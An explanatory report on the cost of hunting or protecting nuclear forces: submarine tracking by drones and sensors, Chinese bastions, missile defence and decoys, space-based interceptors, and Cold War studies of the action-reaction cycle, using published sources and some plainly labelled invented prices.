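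The hunters also can't sink each boat as they find it, because the attack would warn the others. They have to keep tracking the boats they have found while they search for the rest.

Real detection distances may be much shorter than 10 kilometres. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study estimating that an American sonar towed behind a ship would detect a slow Chinese submarine at only one to six kilometres. At three kilometres, the search would take more than three times as long as at 10 kilometres.

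American missile boats patrol an area about ten times as large, so the same hunt for them would take about ten times as long.

### Following with underwater drones

Drones could make trailing cheaper because they need no crew. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes them as cheaper and quicker to build than submarines. His testimony to a US congressional commission gives the Orca, the largest American underwater drone, a range of 12,000 kilometres at 15 kilometres an hour, or about 33 days of travel.

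If each drone uses half its range getting to the missile boat and back, it has about 17 days to follow the boat. If it then spends 33 days in maintenance, it can follow for 17 days out of every 66, so continuous coverage takes four drones. Judging distance by passive sonar is much easier with two drones in different places, which raises the number to eight per boat. Five boats would need 40 drones.

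The difficulty is replacing one tracking drone with another, because the missile submarine can go anywhere and the next drone must find it. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other through the water over 10 kilometres, and that one must always be close enough to take over. Covering 10 million square kilometres with one drone every 10 kilometres in each direction takes about 100,000 drones, not counting those in transit or under repair. At a hypothetical $5 million each, they would cost $500 billion.

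The gap between 40 and 100,000 comes almost entirely from how the drones communicate. Stefanick's figure assumes that they signal only through the water. A drone that released a radio buoy could call a replacement from much farther away, so the navy would need far fewer drones. But each signal could reveal that the missile boat was being followed, giving it time to escape before the replacement arrived.

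Speed would also help the missile boat, whose reactor lets it travel for months without refuelling. In another Chinese study that Stefanick cites, a large drone with an improved power supply had a calculated range of 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, but only 560 at 19. At the higher speed it would run out of power in about 29 hours. A missile boat could outlast the drone by speeding up for a day and a half, though it would make more noise.

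Existing programmes are far from providing such a force. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that the Orca is about five years late and that the Manta Ray, another large American design, should be operational in about a decade. Long-range drones such as the Orca's predecessor also rely on diesel engines, which a missile submarine might hear.

### Whether new sensors could make the sea transparent

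Most of these cost calculations would stop mattering if sensors could detect submarines throughout the ocean, and several analysts expect something close to that. An article from City St George's, a university in London, says that new magnetic sensors could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away, and that ordinary internet cables on the seabed could work as listening devices. The version in the UK Defence Journal suggests that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO quoted in 19FortyFive, thinks submarines' stealth "will be difficult to sustain" as sensors of many kinds spread.

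*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026, in *International Security*) examined the technologies behind these predictions and reached the opposite conclusion. Sanchez found that only one, the use of AI to process passive sonar, improved detection, and that its gains were "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. An earlier summary of the research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains the verdict on each technology, and Stefanick's analysis supplies much of the physics.

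**Quantum sensors** use the behaviour of atoms to measure very small changes, such as the distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Sanchez found that they do not address what currently limits detection. A hull's magnetic effect weakens with the cube of distance. Existing sensors can detect a submarine at about one kilometre, so detecting it at 20 kilometres would take a sensor 8,000 times as sensitive. Such a sensor would also pick up far more natural variation, and Stefanick points out that a decoy could easily fool it.

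Sanchez judged that space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future before they could track submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes see the disturbance that a fast, shallow submarine leaves on the surface, but missile boats travel slowly and deep. Lidar, which fires laser pulses into the water and measures the reflections, fails in cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time. Stefanick estimated that a satellite moving at seven kilometres a second would need about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to hit a submarine three times as it passed. Those pulses would cover only a narrow strip of sea.

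**Advanced acoustic sensors.** As with quantum sensors, the quality of the microphones is no longer what limits detection. Longer arrays of microphones can separate a faint sound from the background, but moving water scrambles sound as it travels, which reduces the benefit. Background noise also varies widely. In the deep parts of the South China Sea, it differs by a factor of up to 100 between seasons, and in the Barents Sea, where Russian boats patrol, shipping has made it about ten times stronger in a decade. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that warming water is shortening detection distances in most of the areas examined.

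AI helps navies analyze passive sonar data. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert cited in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024), argues that navies have enough good sensors but collect more data, and messier data, than people can sort. The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar during a large Pacific exercise in 2026 (Peck, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, 2026). But software can only work with the sound that reaches the microphone, and a program sensitive enough to detect a very quiet submarine will also mistake more ships, whales and random noise for submarines. Stefanick notes that above a certain rate of false alarms, tracking software can lose its target even with unlimited computing power.

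Even a 25 per cent increase in detection distance from better software would shorten the 180-day search to about 144 days. To save the same time with the old software, the United States would need two or three more hunters on station, at a cost of about $33 billion. Because the software can go into every submarine in the fleet, the cost ratio might favour the disarming side as long as the retaliating side had no countermeasure.

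The retaliating side can use the same software to find the forces hunting its submarines. Stefanick expects that side to gain more than the hunters, because its sensors stay in one place near home and can record the usual sounds of that water for years.

Sanchez relied on unclassified research, and navies do not publish their best results in this field, so the gains from AI may be larger than the article suggests. This problem affects the other conclusions less because they depend on well-known physics.

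*AI below the waterline* (2026), a Brookings study by Bruce Jones and David Victor, reached a similar conclusion by examining a different problem. On land, AI can link sensors and weapons into a network that finds a target and attacks it within minutes. Jones and Victor argue that water severely limits such networks, because devices cannot exchange much data through it, and that stealth will matter more than connections. They describe the seas as "far from transparent", but only "for now". Sanchez and the Brookings study identify separate obstacles, so a breakthrough in sensing would not remove the limits on communication. Stefanick's agreement is weaker confirmation because he is also a Brookings fellow.

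Optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about whether large numbers of drones can make up for their short range. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that cheap drones are small and have little power, so each can sense only a small area whatever method it uses. Covering an ocean would therefore take an enormous number of them, far more than covering a strait. The Hudson Institute's *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage* recommends putting unmanned sensors at such choke points and near an opponent's bases, which would free attack submarines from searching. Predictions that the sea will become transparent could therefore be right about narrow waters but wrong about the open Atlantic and Pacific.

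### China's louder boats and narrow exits

Sanchez's reassurance applies to forces that are survivable now, and China's six missile submarines, all Jin class, may not be. Brookes (2026), the US Navy's director of intelligence, reports in *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* that Chinese military academics see a high risk that American surveillance will detect submarines when they leave port. Horowitz adds that the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to that surveillance.

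The boats are also louder than American ones. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, expects their successor, the Type 096, to be about as quiet as an improved version of the Akula, a Russian attack submarine, and to be China's "first truly survivable undersea second-strike platform", which implies that the Jin class is not truly survivable. In 2018, however, a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that Chinese boats were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. Both judgements could be right if a boat is easy to follow from port but hard to find once it has slipped away.

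To reach the open Pacific from the East China Sea, a Chinese boat normally passes through the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide. The Chinese study of American sonar estimated that a large seabed array, using the simpler of two methods, could detect a slow submarine there at 5 to 52 kilometres, depending on conditions. Since each array covers that distance on either side, a line across the strait would take between 3 and 25 arrays. Adding boats would not raise the cost of the line, which depends on the width of the strait.

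China can avoid the strait by using longer-range missiles. The JL-3, now on Jin-class boats, can fly about 10,000 kilometres, and Brookes says it can reach parts of the United States from waters near China. The boats can therefore stay in a bastion, an area of sea that the owner protects with aircraft, ships, mines and sensors. The missile planned for the Type 096 would reach large parts of the United States from the same waters.

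Inside a bastion, the hunter is also a target. Stefanick describes this as two searches at once, and the chance that the defenders succeed first depends on their relative speed. Take one attack submarine searching 600,000 square kilometres, which would find the missile boat in 125 days on average. If seabed sensors would find the attack submarine in 60 days on average, the chance that they find it first is

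125 ÷ (125 + 60) = 68 per cent

Doubling the number of sensors cuts the 60 days to 30 and raises the chance to 81 per cent. A trailing submarine is at even greater risk, because the missile boat can lead it past the sensors.

Such sensors can be cheap compared with the submarines they threaten. In 2017 Chinese media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. One American attack submarine costs about 14 times as much. This comparison excludes the cost of the ships, aircraft and air defences that make the sensors useful, but China needs most of those anyway to defend its coast.

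This sum leaves out the other work that ships and attack submarines could do if they were not guarding missile boats in a bastion. The United States avoids this burden by sending its missile boats out alone. Chinese boats using a bastion must still leave port through the same exits, where American submarines can wait for them in peacetime.

### More boats, quieter boats or more ocean

The table compares what the retaliating side could buy if ten attack submarines were searching for its five missile boats. After 60 days, the searchers would expect to have missed about two boats. The last columns give the extra attack submarines needed to keep that number at two after each purchase, at $13 billion for each one on station. The $30 billion for another patrol comes from the Columbia-class price, and the other prices in the second column are invented.

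| Purchase | Cost | Extra hunters on station | Their cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth boat on patrol | $30 billion | 1.9 | $25 billion | 0.8 |
| Quieting that halves the detection distance | $15 billion | 10 | $130 billion | 8.7 |
| Longer-range missiles that double the patrol area | $20 billion | 10 | $130 billion | 6.5 |
| Decoys that make the search take half as long again | $1 billion | 5 | $65 billion | 65 |

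Adding one more boat is the worst purchase, as it is with missile trucks that share the same land. With ten boats on patrol instead of five, the ratio for an added boat would fall to about 0.4. The other purchases make every boat harder to find. The ratios for quieting and longer-range missiles stay above 1 even if the invented prices are several times too low. Quieting would have to cost almost $9 billion for each of the fleet's 15 boats before its ratio fell to 1.

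The decoy figure is the least certain. It assumes that a hunter meets a false submarine once every 24 hours of searching and spends 12 hours ruling it out. Russia has advertised a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and can travel about 1,400 kilometres, but whether it works is unknown. As with decoy trucks, a single new way to tell decoys from real submarines could make the whole stock useless.

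Quieting is also worth much more to some navies than to others. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024), says that making American submarines even quieter may be possible but is "cost and industrial-base prohibitive". China has louder submarines and can copy methods other navies have already proved, so its next dollar spent on quieting should buy more. The United States can rely on the size of its patrol areas instead.

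The table also assumes that money is the only limit on how many hunters the disarming side can buy. The two American yards that build attack submarines together deliver about 1.2 a year, too few to replace those retiring. Keeping ten more hunters on station would require 30 more submarines, which would take the yards 25 years to build at that rate, even if the navy retired none. Hoover estimates that expanding the yards significantly would take about a decade of steady funding.

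## Missile defence and the warheads that survive

If the disarming side also owns interceptors, it can miss a few silos, trucks or submarines and still escape most of the retaliation. What matters then is the number of warheads that arrive:

arriving warheads = surviving warheads × chance that each one gets through

In the earlier example, the disarming side aims two warheads at each of 100 silos and expects four silos to survive. If an interceptor costs $100 million (another invented price) and has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, firing two at each surviving warhead lets a quarter of them through, so the disarming side expects one explosion instead of four. The eight interceptors cost $800 million. Achieving the same result by aiming a third warhead at most of the silos would take 94 more warheads, at about $3.8 billion.

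Interceptors also make it cheaper for the disarming side to offset new silos. If the retaliating side adds 40 silos for $4 billion, the disarming side needs 80 more warheads and about six more interceptors to keep the expected number of explosions at one. These cost about $3.8 billion, a cost-exchange ratio of 0.96. Without interceptors, the disarming side would need 130 more warheads to hold the number of surviving warheads at four, and the ratio would be 1.3.

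That sum leaves out the radars, satellites and command network, which the disarming side must buy before any interceptor can work. If exactly four warheads survive, an average of one will explode, and the chance that the interceptors stop all four is only 32 per cent. To raise that chance above 90 per cent, the disarming side must fire six interceptors at each warhead. It also needs spares, because more than four missiles will survive about 37 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if interceptors fail independently, but a flaw in their sensors would affect them all at once.

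### The American studies of 1964

The Pentagon studied this problem in 1964 using real weapons and prices. According to the introduction to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, asked Glenn Kent to compare every means of limiting the damage that a nuclear attack could do to the United States. The main calculations treated the United States as the disarming side, assuming that its missiles would strike Soviet missile sites before the missiles there were fired at American cities.

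Kent's team looked for the cheapest mix of four measures. Fallout shelters would protect people from radioactive dust, and Minuteman missiles would destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Nike-X, a planned system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors, would defend cities, and anti-aircraft missiles beside it would stop bombers from attacking the same cities.

*Damage Limiting* found that saving 60 per cent of American industry and 69 per cent of the population from an attack by 750 Soviet missiles would cost $28.1 billion. About $14.3 billion of that would buy Nike-X for 25 areas, $7.4 billion about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, $5.8 billion shelters and $0.6 billion defences against bombers. Shelters had to come first because they saved more people per dollar than anything else, about a fifth of the population, but they did not protect factories.

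Minuteman could not destroy missiles at unknown locations or at sea, so interceptors had to deal with all of those. If the Soviet Union had 250 such missiles instead of 100, the cost of saving 70 per cent of industry rose from $22 billion to $49 billion. The extra 150 missiles would have cost the Soviet Union about $3 billion at the prices Kent's team used, so the added cost of defence was about 9 times the cost of the missiles.

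The table gives the ratios for adding ordinary missiles. The second column is the cost of offsetting one more missile divided by the missile's price, $25 million. The last column is the inverse of the ratio beside it, which is what the Soviet Union would have had to spend to cancel a dollar of American protection.

| Industry saved | Ratio without counterforce | Ratio with counterforce, three Soviet missiles per site | Ratio with counterforce, one missile per site | Soviet cost to cancel $1, one missile per site |
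|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | $0.56 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | $0.50 |
| 70% | 10.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 | $0.33 |

Counterforce made the defence affordable only because the Soviet Union had grouped its missiles in threes, so one American warhead could destroy a whole group. Spreading them out would have raised the cost to the United States of saving 70 per cent of industry from about $49 billion to $65 billion.

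*A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, finished that September, also included fighter aircraft and submarine hunting. Against $12 billion worth of Soviet ICBMs, the United States would have needed $13.1 billion to save 70 per cent of its population and $25.7 billion to save 85 per cent. Against $24 billion worth, it would have needed $31.2 billion and $52 billion. To offset each extra dollar of Soviet spending, the United States would therefore have had to spend about $1.50 to keep saving 70 per cent and $2.20 to keep saving 85 per cent.

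These results depended on who fired first. Against a larger Soviet force that included submarines and bombers, a $54.5 billion programme would save 80 per cent of Americans if the United States destroyed the missile sites in time. If the Soviet Union fired everything at cities first, the same programme would save 56 per cent.

In *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a December 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wrote that the Soviet Union could prevent the United States from assuring the survival of more than 80 per cent of its people, and that the achievable share might be lower. Whenever the United States added defences, the Soviet Union could add missiles at an extra cost "substantially less than the extra cost to us". McNamara therefore put first the ability to retaliate after any attack. He thought that the ability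 to kill about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy more than two-thirds of its industry would be enough to deter. Spending on protection beyond that had to be justified by the lives it would save per dollar, which would fall as spending rose.

The introduction to Kent's memoir goes further, saying the study found that a larger attack could overwhelm any investment in limiting damage, and would cost less. But the September study concluded that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage at reasonable cost, and that for some mixes of Soviet forces, saving 70 per cent of the population cost less than those forces did. The introduction's stronger claim fits high levels of protection and a Soviet Union that had dispersed and hidden its missiles.

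A country trying to disarm a rival needs to save a high share of its own people. The United States expected to have 210 million people by 1970, so a programme that saved 85 per cent of them would still have left more than 30 million dead. No government would call that a successful disarming strike, and the ratios at the higher survival levels it would want were worse than any in the table.

### Decoys, extra warheads and low routes

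A long-range missile's engines burn for a few minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for up to half an hour, and most existing interceptors are designed to hit them there. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it down. A missile can therefore release decoys alongside its warheads, and a defence that cannot tell them apart must shoot at everything.

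Kent's team also estimated the cost of missile defence. It assumed that a Soviet missile aimed at an undefended city would carry one ten-megaton warhead. Against a city with Nike-X, the same missile would carry five 200-kiloton warheads and 22 decoys that the radars could not distinguish from them. Shooting down each object cost about $2 million, so stopping all 27 would cost $54 million, about 2.5 times the cost of the missile, which was about $22 million after allowing for those that failed. Even if the defence stopped nothing, it would have cut the missile's total yield from ten megatons to one by forcing the Soviet Union to replace one large warhead with five smaller ones.

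The retaliating side cannot be sure its decoys will work, because it cannot test them against the enemy's radars. Kent's team therefore assumed that American missiles would carry more and smaller real warheads instead of decoys, with five warheads per thousand pounds of payload. The Soviet Union would have to spend $10 million on interceptors to stop those five, while the United States would spend about $7 million on new submarine missiles to deliver them. The resulting ratio of defence cost to missile cost is 1.4, compared with 2.5 for decoys, but it does not depend on decoys working.

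Nike-X interceptors would have used nuclear explosions, which can destroy a warhead from some distance away. Today's American system in Alaska and California, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has to hit the warhead directly. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, writes that decoys remain an unsolved problem for such interceptors after decades of work. He adds that any country able to build a long-range missile and a warhead small enough for it, such as North Korea, could build effective decoys.

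Decoys cancel most of the benefit of interceptors in the silo example. Suppose each missile releases nine convincing decoys, so the disarming side must fire at ten objects instead of one. Offsetting 40 more silos then takes 64 extra interceptors instead of about six, which brings the total cost to $9.6 billion and raises the cost ratio from 0.96 to 2.4. If better sensors exposed eight of the nine decoys, the ratio would fall to about 1.1. Outsiders could not know which figure was right, and the two governments might not know either.

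The retaliating side can also send its warheads by a route the interceptors cannot cover. In a fractional orbital bombardment system, a missile puts its warhead into a low orbit and a small rocket brings it down before it completes one orbit. The Soviet Union had such a system from 1968 until the early 1980s, and China tested something similar in 2021. Its best-known advantage is that a warhead can approach the United States from the south, away from the interceptors in Alaska. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, point out that a large radar in Florida would still detect it, and that the United States could move ships with interceptors into its path.

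A low orbit avoids interceptors better than one that approaches from the south. At an altitude of about 120 kilometres, the thin air heats a fast interceptor enough to blind its infrared sensor, so a warhead at that height would pass below the reach of American interceptors even on the usual northern route. Ground radars would also detect it only from about 1,000 kilometres away, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for an ordinary warhead.

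A missile using the low route can deliver only a third to a half as much payload, because reaching orbit takes more speed and the missile must also carry the rocket that brings the warhead down. Wright and Fetter's rule is that if the low route cuts the number of warheads to a third but lets all of them through, it is better only when fewer than a third of ordinary warheads would get through. In the silo example without decoys, 25 per cent got through, so the low route would be slightly better for missiles that could carry three warheads. Once the missiles carry good decoys, the ordinary route delivers more.

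### Why interceptors in orbit are mostly in the wrong place

An interceptor could avoid the decoys by hitting the missile during the boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The missile is then bright, slow and in one piece, and destroying it stops every warhead on board from reaching its target. A missile launched from the middle of China or Russia is too far from any ship or ground base for an interceptor to reach it in time, so a defence that works everywhere has to be based in space.

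Like the radar satellites that hunt for missile trucks, interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most are over oceans or friendly countries. *A Summary Study* gives an early cost estimate for one such system, BAMBI. Keeping ten satellites over the Soviet launch area would have required 270 in orbit, at about $5 billion over five years. Each would have carried three interceptors, putting 30 within reach. If 60 per cent of those worked, they would destroy 18 missiles launched at the same moment, at about $280 million each. Kent's team left BAMBI out of its final mix, partly because the system's usefulness depended so heavily on how quickly the Soviet Union fired its missiles.

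In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in space. Wright analyses one proposal for these interceptors, Brilliant Swarms, which the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton presented two months later. It would put up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each into orbit, and the company priced it at $25 billion.

Wright's case against it begins with the time available. American, Russian and probably Chinese solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and an interceptor can use only part of that:

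1. Early-warning satellites cannot reliably detect the missile for about 30 seconds.
2. The defence needs another 15 seconds to estimate where the missile is going.
3. Wright allows 30 seconds for a decision to fire.
4. The interceptor must hit at least five seconds before the engines stop, or the warhead will already be fast enough to reach its target area.

That leaves 100 seconds. If the 2,000 satellites are spread as evenly as possible, each interceptor must be able to fly about 510 kilometres in that time to leave no gaps in coverage. This requires a large rocket, and the satellite would weigh about 2.5 tonnes. If the defence fired without taking time to decide, the satellite could weigh about 855 kilograms, still more than ten times as much as the heaviest one in the proposal.

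Lighter satellites leave gaps in coverage. Wright calculates that with 2,000 satellites of 240 kilograms each, interceptors could reach only 23 per cent of the sky at a latitude of 45 degrees. Orbits are predictable, so the retaliating side would know when a gap was overhead and could launch through it. Wright concludes that partial coverage is in practice equivalent to none.

Even 2,000 heavy satellites would put only one interceptor within reach of a missile over much of the sky. If two missiles launch from the same place at the same time, one gets through. Putting five interceptors at each point, as Booz Allen proposed, would take 10,000 satellites.

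Each extra missile in a simultaneous launch requires the disarming side to add 2,000 satellites. At Booz Allen's price of about $10 million each, that is $20 billion to counter one missile and silo worth $100 million, or 200 times as much. The satellites would last only four or five years. Wright estimates that Brilliant Swarms would cost $85 billion to $105 billion over 20 years, rather than $25 billion, and a system with satellites heavy enough to work would cost more.

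A first strike would reduce this advantage. The surviving missiles might be few and far apart, and an interceptor that cannot reach a missile in one province may reach one in another. In the evenly spread arrangement, the next satellite in the same orbit is only about a minute behind, so crews that fired whenever they could would face a new interceptor each time. They would do better to wait and fire together. A surviving submarine can do this alone, since it fires all its missiles from one place.

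The retaliating side has other ways to counter the defence, and most are cheap. It can launch some rockets without warheads, because the defence would have to commit its interceptors before it could tell the difference. It can use small ground-launched missiles to destroy the satellites about to pass overhead, opening a gap in the defence for the few minutes it needs. The most thorough countermeasure is a missile that burns faster. Wright cites Pentagon studies which found that engines could finish burning in under a minute, only about 15 seconds after the defence had worked out where to aim. New engines would be expensive for a state with hundreds of missiles already in service, but it could fit them when it next replaced its missiles.

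### Whether cheap rockets change the answer

Supporters of space-based interceptors reply that such estimates use outdated prices. Reusable rockets have made launches much cheaper, and companies now build communications satellites by the thousand. Booz Allen's presenters planned to use off-the-shelf parts for this reason.

The objection is partly right. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office recalculated some of its older estimates for a small system meant to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. Lower launch costs cut the estimated 20-year cost of the cheapest version by 39 per cent, from $264 billion to $161 billion, and of the most expensive by 35 per cent, from $831 billion to $542 billion. But the cheapest version would still use up most of the roughly $175 billion that President Trump gave that month as the price of all of Golden Dome.

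A fall of that size is far too small to matter against a large salvo. To break even with a $100 million missile, 2,000 satellites would have to cost $50,000 each, including the launch. At a hypothetical launch price of only $100 per kilogram, putting one 2.5-tonne satellite into orbit would cost about $250,000, so the disarming side would spend more than the missile cost even if the satellites themselves were free.

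If the surviving missiles are instead so scattered that each set of 2,000 satellites can stop ten of them, the break-even price rises to $500,000 per satellite. That leaves about $250,000 to build each one, with a large rocket, steering engines and infrared sensors. Booz Allen estimates 40 times that for a much smaller satellite. Even if AI-run factories could close the gap, as some forecasts suggest, the disarming side would still have to replace the whole set every four or five years, while a missile in a silo can last for decades.

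Cheaper production could matter more for ground-based interceptors, because every one that can reach the warheads' path is useful. At the 1964 prices, Nike-X would have broken even with a Soviet missile if the cost of shooting down each object had fallen from $2 million to about $800,000. Mass production has cut the price of other goods by more than that. But the calculation holds the number of decoys at 22, and the Soviet Union could have responded to cheaper interceptors by adding decoys. Lower prices would therefore help the disarming side most if the missiles had no room for more decoys or if its sensors could pick out the real warheads.

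## What the historical record shows about attack and adaptation

An owner who picks the right protection can usually keep warheads alive for less than a rival must spend to destroy them. But governments sometimes pick the wrong protection, or pick the right one too late. Many strategists think the Cold War settled whether this matters. Whenever one superpower found a way to threaten the other's weapons, the other hid them, hardened them or built more, and retaliation stayed possible. Strategists call this pattern the action-reaction cycle. The claim that it favours survivability has three premises:

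1. The threatened state notices the threat before its rival can use it.
2. The state can afford an answer that works.
3. The state builds enough of that answer in time.

A cost-exchange ratio above 1 supports only the premise about affordability. The other two premises are about intelligence, politics and speed, and the only way to test them is against the historical record.

### McNamara's cycle and Wohlstetter's objections

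Robert McNamara gave the best-known account of the cycle in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that the United States had to be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise first strike, and that planners had to assume a "worst plausible case". He estimated that about 400 one-megaton warheads would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, while American forces on alert carried more than 2,200.

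A large margin like that protects against bad luck, but it also looks to the other side like preparation for a first strike. McNamara concluded that a build-up on either side, or even the prospect of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Krepon, *Action, Reaction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014). His main example was missile defence. He argued that if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it (US Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967.

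McNamara had contributed to the cycle himself. In December 1962 he privately advised President Kennedy to buy twice the estimated requirement for nuclear forces.

Albert Wohlstetter called the theory a "portentous tautology" in 1974. Two years later he tested the factual claims behind it in an essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009). One claim was that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces and then overbuilt in response. Wohlstetter compared the long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1972 with what the Soviet Union had deployed by 1972. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only 2 of 51 cases, and even the top of the range reached the actual number in only 9.

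The other claim was that American spending kept spiralling. Wohlstetter found that the budget for strategic forces had fallen from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976, in constant dollars. He also questioned the claim's logic, because expecting a very large threat can persuade a government to give up. McNamara had used this argument against a heavy missile defence.

Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be, because each year's forecast covered much of the same Soviet build-up. A reply in the New York Review of Books argued that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out greater than the official worst case. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) checks later American estimates against papers from a senior Soviet official. In 1981 and 1982 American intelligence predicted about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988, while Soviet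 plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. American intelligence also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Both sides may have been partly right, because American officials underestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the 1960s and overestimated their quality a decade later.

The Soviet build-up was also only partly a response to American moves. Podvig attributes it mainly to the inertia of the arms industry, and finds that Soviet planners chose three different missiles partly to satisfy rival design bureaus. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, joked that the Soviets built up whether the United States built up or slowed down. But the two states did watch each other. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, described each side as almost desperately attentive to the other's weapons, though he agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misleads.

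A threatened state's retaliatory forces can remain survivable without the automatic reaction that McNamara described, as long as the state protects them, for whatever reason, before a rival can exploit their weakness.

### Soviet bombers and missiles around 1960

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), a study of how the United States located Soviet nuclear forces, reports that American intelligence in the 1950s knew more about Soviet air bases than many RAND analysts, who wrongly assumed that the bases were secret and well protected. A project called Wringer had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Spy planes added photographs, and from the summer of 1960 Corona satellites could photograph the whole country. That year Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew what intelligence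 had found, wrote that Soviet bombers took six to eight hours to load and were "sitting ducks".

The Soviet Union could have afforded a better force. *Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capability in Central War, 1970* (Hoffman, Averch and colleagues, 1963), a RAND report for the US Air Force, describes three forces the Soviet Union might have had by 1970. Two of them continued existing habits, at a steady cost of about $11 billion a year for missiles, bombers and all kinds of defence. The third was what American analysts thought a sensible Soviet planner would build, with 400 missiles in very hard silos and another 400 on submersible barges. In the report, spending on this force grows by 5 per cent a year, so if it started at the same level as the others, it would cost about 16 per cent more over the seven years from 1964 to 1970. This force would leave the Soviet Union able to do great damage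 whatever weapons the United States was likely to have by the early 1970s.

Hoffman and colleagues thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to build this force, because it would have to scrap missiles it had just bought. Its past choices also looked poor. During the 1950s it had spent six or seven times as much on anti-aircraft guns as on its two long-range bomber programmes. In 1961 the guns still took at least a fifth of its air-defence budget, although they were nearly useless against modern aircraft. Its missiles took hours to prepare, and it was reluctant to mount warheads on them in peacetime. Hoffman and colleagues blamed bureaucracy, and noted that the equality with the United States many people had predicted was "unaccountably delayed".

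The Soviet Union responded by building many missiles, and by 1970 it had 1,254 new ICBMs, according to Podvig's figures, more than in any of RAND's three forces. But 982 of them were UR-100s, in silos that could withstand only about 30 psi, no more than the truck planned for Midgetman. A 500-kiloton warhead could miss such a silo by 1,250 metres and still destroy it.

The large number of Soviet silos protected the missiles in them while each American missile could attack only one target. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles, about 1.4 for each new Soviet silo, and some of its submarines were always in port. Multiple-warhead missiles removed this protection in the 1970s.

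Soviet officials had already begun to argue over what to do next, in a dispute they called the "small civil war". They could keep the vulnerable missiles, which made sense only if the Soviet Union fired first, or pay for stronger silos and missiles that could be launched after an attack. They chose the second option and began deploying the new missiles in 1974, about ten years after RAND's warning and 14 years after satellites had made the whole force easy to find.

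Historians disagree about when the American advantage ended. Long and Green cite Richard Betts, who argues that the United States could never have prevented retaliation once it lost its nuclear monopoly, and Daryl Press, who thinks any such ability ended in the early 1960s. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 1985) puts the end of the American counterforce advantage in the mid-1970s. The dates differ partly because they refer to different abilities, and destroying most of a rival's missiles is much easier than escaping retaliation.

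### American silos and accurate Soviet missiles

In April 1969, five years before the Soviet Union deployed its first missile with independently aimed warheads, Wohlstetter told a Senate committee that the US Minuteman silos would be vulnerable by the late 1970s unless the government added protection. He calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9 missiles could destroy about 95 per cent of the force if they became slightly more accurate than expected. Ralph Lapp, an opponent of missile defence, had calculated that 500 to 750 Minuteman missiles would survive. Wohlstetter pointed out that this result depended on Soviet warheads typically missing by 3,600 to 5,500 feet.

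Accuracy has such a large effect because of how the chance of destroying a silo is calculated:

chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

R is the distance within which the warhead destroys its target. CEP, the circular error probable, is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. Take a silo that can withstand 2,000 psi and a 500-kiloton warhead, which gives an R of about 307 metres. American intelligence put the CEP of the new Soviet missiles of the late 1970s at 220 to 280 metres. Podvig found that in Soviet flight tests it was about 400. If every warhead works, the difference looks like this:

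| CEP | One warhead destroys the silo | Two warheads destroy it | Survivors out of 1,000 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 metres (American estimate) | 65% | 88% | about 120 |
| 400 metres (Soviet tests) | 33% | 56% | about 440 |

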